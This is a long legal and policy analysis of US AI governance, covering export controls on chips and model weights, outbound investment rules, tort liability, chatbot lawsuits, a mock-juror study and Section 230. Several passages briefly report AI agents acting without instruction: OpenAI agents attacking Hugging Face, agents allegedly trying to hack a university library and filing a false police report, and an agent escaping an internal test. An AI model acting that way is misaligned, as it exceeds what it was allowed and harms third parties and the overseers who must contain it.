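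The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of denial for applications to export to China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. An applicant can overcome it only with evidence specific to its case. For many other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the rule also required a license but presumed approval. Ownership mattered as well as location, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore faced the same presumption of denial as its parent. For some less powerful chips, an exporter could notify BIS and learn within 25 days whether it needed a license. BIS had received 66 such notifications when GAO reported.

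BIS issued the chip rules as interim final rules, which bind companies before the public has finished commenting. The 2018 act exempts export controls from the usual duty to publish a draft first. BIS could therefore revise the chip rules repeatedly, while its reporting rule for AI developers never got past the draft stage. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip (Holland & Knight, 2024).

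Breaking the export rules also carried much heavier penalties than ignoring the BIS survey of AI developers. A person who willfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. In 2024, BIS could fine a company about $365,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, without proving willfulness. It can also bar a company from exporting. GAO did not assess whether the chip rules were achieving their aims.

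### Rented chips and the cloud proposal

BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity from a data center was not an export, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. The October 2023 rule covered chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly state whether that included chips the entity only rented remotely.

*BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. Some of those chips were probably smuggled onward, but a Chinese developer also seemed free to train a model in Malaysia on chips it could not legally buy.

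A foreign company could also rent chips in the United States. In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule for American cloud providers that would have covered such customers. The proposal drew on two executive orders. The first, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, concerned foreign hackers who rented American servers. President Biden's Order 14110 added the training of large AI models.

Under the proposal, a provider would have had to collect and verify each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and contact details, and make its foreign resellers do the same. It would also have had to certify its procedures to BIS every year. It would have had 15 days to report any foreign customer's transaction that it knew could result in the training of a large model able to assist cyberattacks. BIS planned to publish the technical definition of such a model separately. The Commerce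 Secretary could also have ordered providers to restrict or cut off customers from a particular country.

This proposal would not have required foreign customers to get a license, and it would not have applied to American customers. BIS took comments until late April 2024. On 31 December the proposal was still a draft, so cloud providers had no obligations under it. The revocation of Order 14110 three weeks later removed one of the proposal's two legal bases but left the other, President Trump's 2021 order, in place.

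### American investment in Chinese AI

The Treasury's outbound investment rule limits what Americans may fund abroad. It carries out an August 2023 executive order and, like the cloud proposal, is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Treasury issued the final rule on 28 October 2024, but it did not take effect until 2 January 2025, so it applied to no deals in 2024.

The rule covers investments by Americans and American companies in Chinese businesses, including those of Hong Kong and Macau, that develop advanced chips, quantum technology or certain AI systems. It bans some deals and requires investors to report others within 30 days of completing them. For AI, the rule text draws these lines:

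| What the Chinese company develops | Consequence for the American investor |
|---|---|
| A model trained with more than 10^23 operations | must report the deal |
| A model trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequences | may not invest |
| A model trained with more than 10^25 operations | may not invest |
| A system intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | may not invest, whatever the compute |
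| A system intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots | must report the deal |

The general ban begins at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold that triggered reporting inside the United States. An American fund could not invest in a Chinese developer that had trained a model the size of GPT-4, but it could invest in OpenAI without reporting it. The Treasury worried less about the money than about the support that comes with it, such as management help and introductions to other investors and skilled staff. The rule exempts publicly traded shares for the same reason, since a small investor who buys stock in Alibaba provides no such support.

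The maximum penalties for violating the investment rules are close to those for export violations, and the Treasury can also force an investor to sell its stake. In December 2025 Congress wrote an outbound investment program into the annual defense act and gave the Treasury 450 days to issue new regulations.

### Closed model weights in January 2025

Until January 2025, no category on the government's export control list specifically covered model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security added one on 13 January, a week before President Biden left office. Its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes a license requirement for sending abroad the weights of closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) if training took at least 10^26 operations. Companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied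 countries could send such weights abroad without a license, except to countries under an arms embargo. An American developer could therefore run its model from its own data center in Brazil without a license, but not in China.

The control also applied to some weights that foreign companies produced on chips made with American technology. The same rule set national quotas for chips. Applications were presumed approved until a country reached its quota and refused after that.

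The rule exempted models with published weights. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the threshold for control would have risen as open models improved. Exempting published weights would be a strange choice for a safety rule, because anyone can download them, including the armed forces this rule was meant to keep from having them. It makes more sense in an export rule, because export law generally does not reach published software and there is little point in requiring a license to export something already on the internet.

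The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave reasons that resembled those for a safety law. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. But BIS addressed those dangers by controlling which countries and companies could hold the model weights, and left developers free to release the same models in the United States.

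Companies did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS promised a formal rescission and a replacement. Both took another eighteen months, during which the rule stayed in the regulations but was not enforced.

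### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect three days later. It rescinded the January 2025 rule, including the category for model weights, without replacing that category.

Its main new provision deals with rented chips. An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent headquartered, in China or another embargoed country. Linked data centers count as one. The license requirement also applies to the data center itself if it takes on such customers after the chips arrive. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that BIS expects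 exporters to keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers' ownership, and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. These checks resemble the ones BIS proposed for American cloud providers in 2024.

An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 750 of them. Running at full speed for a year, they would perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Reaching 10^26 would take more than four years. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power for ordinary business, but not enough to train a model near the 2026 frontier in a useful time. The rule exempts recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. BIS will decide applications case by case, without presuming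 denial.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates also require a license, with an exception for preapproved companies.

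It is uncertain whether BIS has the power to do this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. BIS now says that the phrase "for an entity" already covered rentals in 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past rentals "contestable", and they seem weaker than that given its earlier advice. If BIS is right, the rental gap of 2024 never existed in law, though companies had good reason to believe it did and BIS did little to correct them.

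The administration had meanwhile relaxed the controls on sales. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a chip about as fast as the H100, to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Licensing lets officials approve sales as well as block them, and here their decisions changed with the president's trade policy. At the start of December, members of both parties were trying to add stricter chip provisions to the annual defense bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

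### A dangerous model sold at home

These controls resemble safety regulation, but they have a different purpose. The chip rules have a license requirement, a measurable limit, checks on customers and severe penalties, and BIS defends them by pointing to weapons and cyberattacks. They may also make the world safer, because a Chinese military laboratory with fewer chips can train fewer models and do less with them.

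None of these controls would have applied to the imaginary company that released its hacking model in October 2024. It bought its chips from Nvidia in the United States, trained the model in an American data center with American investors' money, and sold access to American customers. It exported no chips, so it needed no export license. The cloud proposal was not final and covered only foreign customers. The investment rule was not yet in effect and covered only money going to China. The control on weights did not exist yet, and it would not have applied to weights that stayed in the United States.

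The January 2025 rule would not have applied if the company had sold access to a customer in France, because the weights would have stayed in the United States. If the company had published the weights for anyone to download, the rule would have exempted them. The company would have needed a license only if it had sent a private copy of the weights to an embargoed country such as China. Safety test results would not have changed any of these outcomes, because the rule depended on training compute and destination.

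The government's June 2026 action against Anthropic is the hardest case for this view. Officials targeted particular models, apparently because of their capabilities, but they used export control law, which treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. The measure blocked people who were not US citizens, so it did not apply to an American planning to attack a hospital with the same model.

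## Liability for AI harm under state tort law

If criminals had used the imaginary company's model to attack a hospital in October 2024, the federal computer-crime law would have let the hospital sue them, but they would have been hard to find and probably unable to pay. That law expressly bars suits under it over negligently designed software, so a claim against the developer would have depended on state tort law.

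Tort law can cover a technology without mentioning it. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare in May 2024 that it already applied to frontier developers, because by default it governs a vast range of risky activities. The policy analyst Dean Ball notes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that most American attempts to pass a general liability law for software developers have failed, but that tort law applies to these developers unless a statute says otherwise.

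### Negligence, product liability and vicarious liability

To win a negligence suit, the injured person (the plaintiff) must prove that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused actual damage.

Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product pays for the resulting injuries even if it was careful. The defect can be in manufacturing, such as a cracked bottle in a batch of good ones, in the design, which affects every unit, or in a failure to warn of a danger. In many states, a plaintiff who alleges a design defect has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which makes the claim much like negligence. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, favors product liability for AI because a court can examine the product instead of the developer's often opaque practices. A seller whose assurances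 turn out to be false may also owe damages for breach of warranty. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* gives the example of software that reads MRI scans.

Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong. For example, employers generally have to pay for harm their employees negligently cause at work. It is uncertain whether this can extend to AI agents. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it and says it cannot be a legal agent.

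### What the hospital would have to prove

Duty is easiest to establish when someone is physically hurt, because people generally have to take reasonable care not to injure others. Courts are much less willing to make a careless stranger pay for purely financial losses. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused compensation to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of people out of a Los Angeles neighborhood. A hospital that paid to repair its network and notify its patients after a cyberattack might be denied compensation for the same reason. The family of a patient who died because the attack shut down the emergency room would have a better claim.

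In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should widen this duty to let people recover for financial or emotional injury if a model behaved much like a person committing a serious wrong.

To decide whether a developer breached its duty, courts can use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company should take a precaution if its cost is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a filter that blocks hacking requests costs $1 million and would remove a 1% chance of a $500 million attack. The expected loss is $5 million, so leaving out the filter is negligent. (Atkinson and Morrison (2024), in *Unsettled Law*, state the rule correctly and then reverse it in the next sentence.)

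The formula is harder to apply when nobody outside the company knows which precautions were available. Atkinson and Morrison note that courts often look to industry custom, but AI developers keep many of their methods secret. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, adds that the plaintiff has to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and that under current law, not building the model does not count. The hospital would have less trouble with this because the imaginary company knew what its model could do. It could have blocked hacking requests or given software makers a few weeks to repair the flaws first.

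To prove causation, the hospital would have to show that the attack would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. If the criminals reached the model through the developer's servers, the server logs might identify them. The developer could still argue that they would have used a rival's model, which is a good defense only when other models have the same ability. The hospital would also have to show that this kind of harm was a foreseeable result of the carelessness.

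Finally, there has to be damage. A dangerous release that happens to hurt nobody gives nobody a negligence claim, however reckless it was.

### Misuse, modification, open weights and autonomous agents

A company can be liable for harm caused by another person's crime if the risk of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless. A landlord who ignores broken locks, for example, may have to compensate a tenant whom an intruder attacks. Courts are more hesitant to impose liability when the defendant has no relationship with either the criminal or the victim, and when the product has many lawful uses. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, concludes that developers face significant liability exposure for misuse, but that the outcome is uncertain and states may differ markedly. It also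 warns that a developer may substantially increase its exposure by falling short of the industry's leading safety practices.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a business modifies a model. A manufacturer is usually not liable for a defect that a buyer created by substantially altering its product, but many states make an exception for alterations the manufacturer could have foreseen. The supplier of a sound component is usually not liable for the finished product unless it helped to integrate the component into the product's design. A company might accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on its own documents. If the developer knew that this often happened and didn't tell its customers, it could face a claim for failure to warn.

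A developer that releases a model's weights cannot monitor how people use the model or block criminals from using it. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that people with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, often with very little computing power. A court would therefore have to judge the decision to publish the weights. The developer could argue that openness helps researchers and smaller firms, and a court applying Hand's formula would have to count the loss of those benefits as part of the burden of keeping the weights private. Product liability may not apply if the developer gave the model away, because it covers businesses that sell or otherwise commercially distribute products.

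The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows the difficulty of applying tort law to agents that act without instruction. OpenAI could not blame a customer, so a court could ask directly whether it had contained the agents carefully enough. Product liability fits poorly because OpenAI had not sold the model to anyone. Vicarious liability also fits poorly because it makes an employer answer for an employee's wrong, and an agent is not a person who can commit one. Even if a court ignored this, it would have to decide what a reasonable AI agent would have done.

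Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" for such cases. Courts already let some plaintiffs reach a jury without identifying the exact defect, if a product failed in a way that normally happens only when it is defective. He would apply the same idea to negligence when a model does something that closely resembles a crime or an intentional tort, or that clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety. Under this doctrine, Hugging Face could reach a jury without identifying the particular mistake OpenAI made, but it would still have to overcome the rule against recovering purely financial losses.

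### Whether software is a product

A 1998 restatement of product liability law defines a product as tangible personal property, and includes other things if people distribute and use them in a similar way. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a published guide and eating poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, but suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be one.

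A chatbot's answers are information, like a book's, but the developer also decides how the application works, for example whether it checks a user's age or ends a dangerous conversation. Atkinson and Morrison doubt the comparison with books, because a book addresses everyone the same way while a model adapts to what each person tells it.

American courts had not settled by December 2026 whether AI systems are products under product liability law. In October, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The European Union's new product liability legislation expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies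 to products put on the market from 9 December 2026.

### The cases so far

The leading American case at the end of 2024 was Megan Garcia's lawsuit, filed in a Florida federal court that October, against Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI chatbot service, along with its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with one of the service's chatbots. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims continue, including negligence and product liability. The judge treated the application as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. She also let a claim against Google continue on the theory that it had supplied a component. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but the judge was not prepared to accept this so early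 in the case.

The judge ruled only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a claim. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other courts can follow it but do not have to.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam Raine's parents are suing the company in a California state court over his suicide. According to Orlins's *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, their complaint alleges that OpenAI's own monitoring had flagged 377 of the 16-year-old's messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. If the plaintiffs prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to dispute foreseeability. OpenAI responded in November 2025 that he had broken its terms of use and evaded its safeguards by claiming to be writing a story, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. The case does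 not seem to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss a federal case against OpenAI over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a separate state case over his mother's death has joined about a dozen others against the company. The judge decided only that both cases could continue at once, not whether OpenAI was liable. The mother's case may matter more for tort law because she was not the user. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

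State governments have also sued, mostly under consumer-protection law. Florida's suit was public by June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable people.

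Two California suits from November 2026 concern AI agents that acted on their own. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate and its statements misleading. The Lithuanian report *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* (tv3.lt) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem all the main AI laboratories face. Four advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business under the state's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents, including an alleged attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups are seeking a court order to change the companies' conduct, which would not compensate anyone.

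By early December 2026, it seems no American court had ordered a frontier developer to pay damages for an injury its model caused. OpenAI had won at least one case outright, in May 2025, when a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false ChatGPT answer, partly because he had not shown what a more careful developer would have done. She also refused to treat releasing a chatbot that can make mistakes as negligent in itself, which is consistent with Weil's reading of the law.

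The plaintiffs' victories closest to AI harm cases involve social media. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and Google liable for a young woman's depression and suicidality, and a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misleading users about safety. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Design to Prevent Youth Mental Health Harms* (2026) expects appeals and argues that litigation can expose new harms but moves more slowly than young people adopt a technology.

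### How mock jurors divide the blame

If one of these cases reaches a jury, the jurors may have to divide the fault by percentage. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people do this when an AI system, which nobody can sue, helped cause the harm. In a preregistered experiment published in November 2026, they asked 199 Americans recruited through the online platform Prolific to act as jurors. Each judged two of four invented incidents: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data.

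In the first phase, participants divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. They then learned that the system was not a legal person and divided the fault again without it. In the last phase, they learned some of the legal rules that turn percentages of fault into money, and a calculator showed them the amounts that each split would produce.

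Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both accidents, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some of the blame at least once. They did so in 97 of the 389 usable judgments. When they could no longer blame the system, they moved some of its share to the victim or the user in 71 of those 97 judgments (73%), rather than moving all of it to the company that deployed the system. Part of this increase is arithmetic, because the remaining shares have to grow to reach 100%. But in 26 of 95 judgments (27%), participants gave the victim or user more than a proportional share.

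Two participants who judged the leaked manuscript show how much this can matter. Both began by giving the victim 10% of the fault, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI system 15%. On a $100,000 loss, with each defendant paying only its own share, their final answers would have these results:

| | Participant who blamed the company for the AI's share | Participant who shifted blame elsewhere |
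|---|---|---|
| Final fault: victim / company / user | 10% / 55% / 35% | 25% / 30% / 45% |
| Company owes | $55,000 | $30,000 |
| User owes | $35,000 | $45,000 |
| Victim receives if the user cannot pay | $55,000 | $30,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues would change the rule to joint and several liability, which makes a negligent company also cover the share of a user who can't pay. The victim would then receive $90,000 in the first case and $75,000 in the second. The change would not restore what a victim loses when jurors shift the AI system's blame onto the victim.

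The experiment found little sign that jurors exaggerate a rich company's fault so that the victim gets paid, as critics of such rules fear. Among participants who learned about a rule with a sharp cutoff, 10 of 258 judgments crossed the cutoff, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant raised the company's share of the fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which it might owe everything, and justified the change with an assumption that was not in the story. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect alone, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

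The study provides little evidence about how jurors would treat a frontier developer. It did not include a developer separate from the company that deployed the system, on the grounds that two companies can divide the cost by contract. Participants also read short descriptions without hearing lawyers' arguments or deliberating with other jurors.

### When the developer cannot pay

Joint and several liability helps only if at least one defendant has enough money, and a developer may not have enough after a catastrophe. Suppose a release carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $50 billion in harm to other people. The expected harm is $5 million, but a developer worth $5 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $500,000. Spending $2 million to remove the risk would benefit society but leave the company's shareholders worse off. A company worth $500 billion would face the same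 problem with a $5 trillion disaster.

Strict liability does not solve this, and can even be worse than negligence. Suppose a different precaution costs $0.3 million and cuts the risk in half:

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to others | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| Developer's expected payment under strict liability | $0.5 million | $0.25 million |
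| Developer's expected payment under negligence | $0.5 million | nothing |

Under strict liability, the $0.3 million precaution would reduce liability by only $0.25 million, so the developer has no financial reason to take it. Under negligence, the precaution would save the developer $0.5 million in liability, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. This advantage of negligence depends on the court knowing which precaution was reasonable, which is least likely when the technology is new.

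Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes using punitive damages in smaller accidents to charge developers in advance for catastrophic harm they could not pay for. In the example, the developer could not pay for $45 billion of the possible harm, so it can ignore an expected loss of $4.5 million. If the same carelessness also creates a 1-in-100 chance of a small accident, a punitive award of $450 million after that accident would add $4.5 million to the developer's expected costs. However, a near miss must still cause someone a compensable injury before there is a case.

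Existing law makes such an award difficult. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and Weil's proposal would require courts or legislatures to drop that condition. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional. If the small accident did $10 million of damage, Weil's award would be 45 times the compensation. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened.

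Compulsory insurance would reach the same total without waiting for an accident. An insurer that covered the other $45 billion would charge at least $4.5 million, and it could charge less to a developer with better safeguards. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarizes Weil's current framework, which combines insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, strict liability, and punitive damages for risks that nobody will insure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) also recommends strict liability for some AI harms and describes AI agents as a growing insurance market. However, insurers base prices on past losses, and no record of AI catastrophes exists. They might refuse to cover $45 billion, or charge every developer the same high price.

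Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* defends strict liability by comparing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law makes people pay for harm from such activities even when they were careful, because no amount of care makes the activities safe. Ramakrishnan replies that a model brings large benefits to people who never pay the developer. A hacking model that helps thousands of hospitals repair their software earns the developer only subscription fees. If the developer also had to pay for every attack made with the model, it might withhold a model that does more good than harm. This objection is persuasive for ordinary misuse but seems weaker for an agent that escapes during an internal test, because the public gets little benefit from a badly contained test.

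Ramakrishnan and Weil disagree about how much tort law can do. Ramakrishnan's 2024 article with van der Merwe and Anderljung treated it as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrived. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the central problem that developers create risks for other people without paying for them. Chen and co-authors, using an economic model of AI products, find that well-designed liability can handle ordinary losses efficiently, but that regulation can do better against extreme ones.

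Ramakrishnan worries most that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers. The imaginary company's alarming test results would become the hospital's best evidence. A company that never ran the tests could say it had not known about the dangers, though a jury might find the failure to test negligent. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, suggest disclosure programs and legal protection for researchers, which would reduce the penalty for finding problems.

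Ball would go further and protect developers that accept oversight. A developer could choose to have a government-approved private body certify that it meets a high standard of care. In return, people harmed by its customers' misuse could not sue it in tort. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), discusses a similar exchange of immunity for audits and transparency. It also describes no-fault compensation schemes, which would pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Ball's plan would give companies a strong reason to join, but the attacked hospital would lose its claim against a certified developer and would need some other fund to pay for the damage.

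## Section 230 and the missing federal liability statute

Dean Ball's plan to protect certified developers from lawsuits would need legislation, and Congress could provide that protection in all fifty states. Congress could also make developers easier to sue. It has done both for other industries, but by the end of 2024 it had passed no liability statute written for AI. The federal law most likely to determine the outcome of a suit over a chatbot's words was Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects online services from liability for content that other people supply.

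### Five ways Congress can change who pays

Congress can create a right to sue, set the standard that a defendant has to meet, cap damages, grant immunity, or preempt state claims. It has used all five outside AI:

| Federal tool | Example outside AI | Position for AI at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Right to sue | Hacking victims can sue the hacker | Only older rights of this kind |
| Standard | Railroads must compensate workers whom their negligence injures | None for AI |
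| Cap on damages | Nuclear operators' liability stops at a fixed sum | None |
| Immunity | A 2005 law protects gunmakers from most suits over crimes committed with their guns | Section 230, if it applies at all |
| Preemption | Federal law blocks many state suits over medical devices that passed the FDA's strictest review | Few AI devices, since most went through a lighter review |

The gun law is the closest precedent for handling liability when someone misuses a general-purpose model. A similar law for AI would probably block the attacked hospital's claim before any court considered whether the developer had been careless.

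### What Section 230 protects

The main clause, Section 230(c)(1), protects any "provider or user of an interactive computer service". The definition covers services that give many users access to a server, which almost certainly includes ChatGPT. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) points out that a model running entirely on someone's laptop might fall outside the definition, but that a small online function, such as checking the time, could bring it back in.

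Section 230 forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of someone else's information. It covers defamation claims because they depend on publication, but it may not cover claims about a product's design. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, which they blamed for a fatal car crash. The court allowed the suit because the claim concerned the filter rather than anyone's message.

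Finally, the information must come from "another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". A service that helped to develop a text can therefore share responsibility for it and lose its protection.

Courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that Roommates.com had done so by making users state their sex and whether they had children, and then matching people on the answers. The same court decided in 2016 that Yelp did not become the author of a bad review by turning it into a star rating.

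Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims, so copyright suits against AI developers can go ahead even if courts decide that it protects chatbot output.

### A quotation, a summary, an invention and a recipe

A search result that quotes a web page has the best claim to immunity under Section 230. Colin O'Kroley sued Google because a search snippet ran together neighboring entries in a list of court cases and seemed to link him to a child-indecency case. In 2016 a federal appeals court protected Google because the words came from the website. Henderson and colleagues doubt that quoting is always enough. A model once answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a medical site's list of things not to do. They think a court might deny immunity for that answer because the selection reversed the meaning. O'Kroley's case is some evidence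 against this view, since Google's snippet was also misleading, though a search page also shows readers where to check.

Section 230 may protect some AI summaries and not others. Suppose a newspaper reports that the police questioned a builder about a theft. If the summary states that the builder was convicted, the model supplied the defamatory part, and the service probably has no immunity. If the newspaper itself wrongly reported a conviction, the service can argue that it only passed the error on. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. The case could depend largely on whether any source contained that claim.

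Section 230 should not apply to an accusation that a model invents, because no other "information content provider" wrote it. For example, an older version of ChatGPT falsely claimed that Lemley, one of the article's three authors, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Section 230 might apply if a user typed in a rumor and asked the model to polish the wording, because the user would then have supplied the defamatory part.

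Dangerous instructions raise the same question of authorship. A model resembles a search engine if it recites a published bomb recipe, but not if it works out a new one. In the hospital example, the developer probably would not be immune if its model had found the software flaw and written the attack program itself. Even without immunity, the developer would be liable only if the hospital proved negligence or another tort.

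### For and against immunity

In February 2023 the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos. Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that AI could now write poetry and polemics, which "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and that this was not protected. He then asked the lawyer to assume this was right as the premise for a question about recommendations. The Court decided the case that May without interpreting Section 230. The statute's two main drafters, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, also said that it does not cover AI chatbots, although courts give little weight to legislators' statements made decades later.

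Gorsuch's verbs come from Section 230 itself, which includes among protected providers those whose software can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". This is the best textual argument for immunity, because a summary is a digest. The lawyer Jess Miers made the broader case in Techdirt in March 2023, arguing that a chatbot's answers derive from other people's material much as search snippets do. There is also a practical argument for immunity, since developers that fear lawsuits may make their models refuse useful questions, and a small company may not survive a lawsuit even if it would win. Henderson and colleagues accept part of this, warning that a developer worried about defamation could train its model to write only flattering things about people, which would hide real wrongdoing.

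The argument from training data goes too far. Journalists also learn from what others have written, but nobody would treat a false story as information provided by their sources if the sources never said it. The argument about analyzing and digesting is stronger, but it supports immunity only when the harmful claim was in the material the model digested. Henderson and colleagues reach a similar position and oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability.

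They also identify an awkward incentive against safety work, which could weaken a company's claim to immunity. A company that hires people to write careful model answers looks more like the author of the output than one that relies on its users' ratings. The effect is probably small for a chatbot that writes its own text, since its developer has little immunity to lose. A website that only hosts other companies' models may be immune even when the models' developers are not.

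Courts have mostly approached the question through social media cases. In August 2024 a federal appeals court revived a suit against TikTok over the death of a ten-year-old girl after the app showed her a video of a choking challenge. The court reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, not information from someone else. Another appeals court disagreed in February 2025 in a case about Facebook's algorithm. If recommending a stranger's video can count as a company's own speech, it is hard to see why text generated by its AI model would not.

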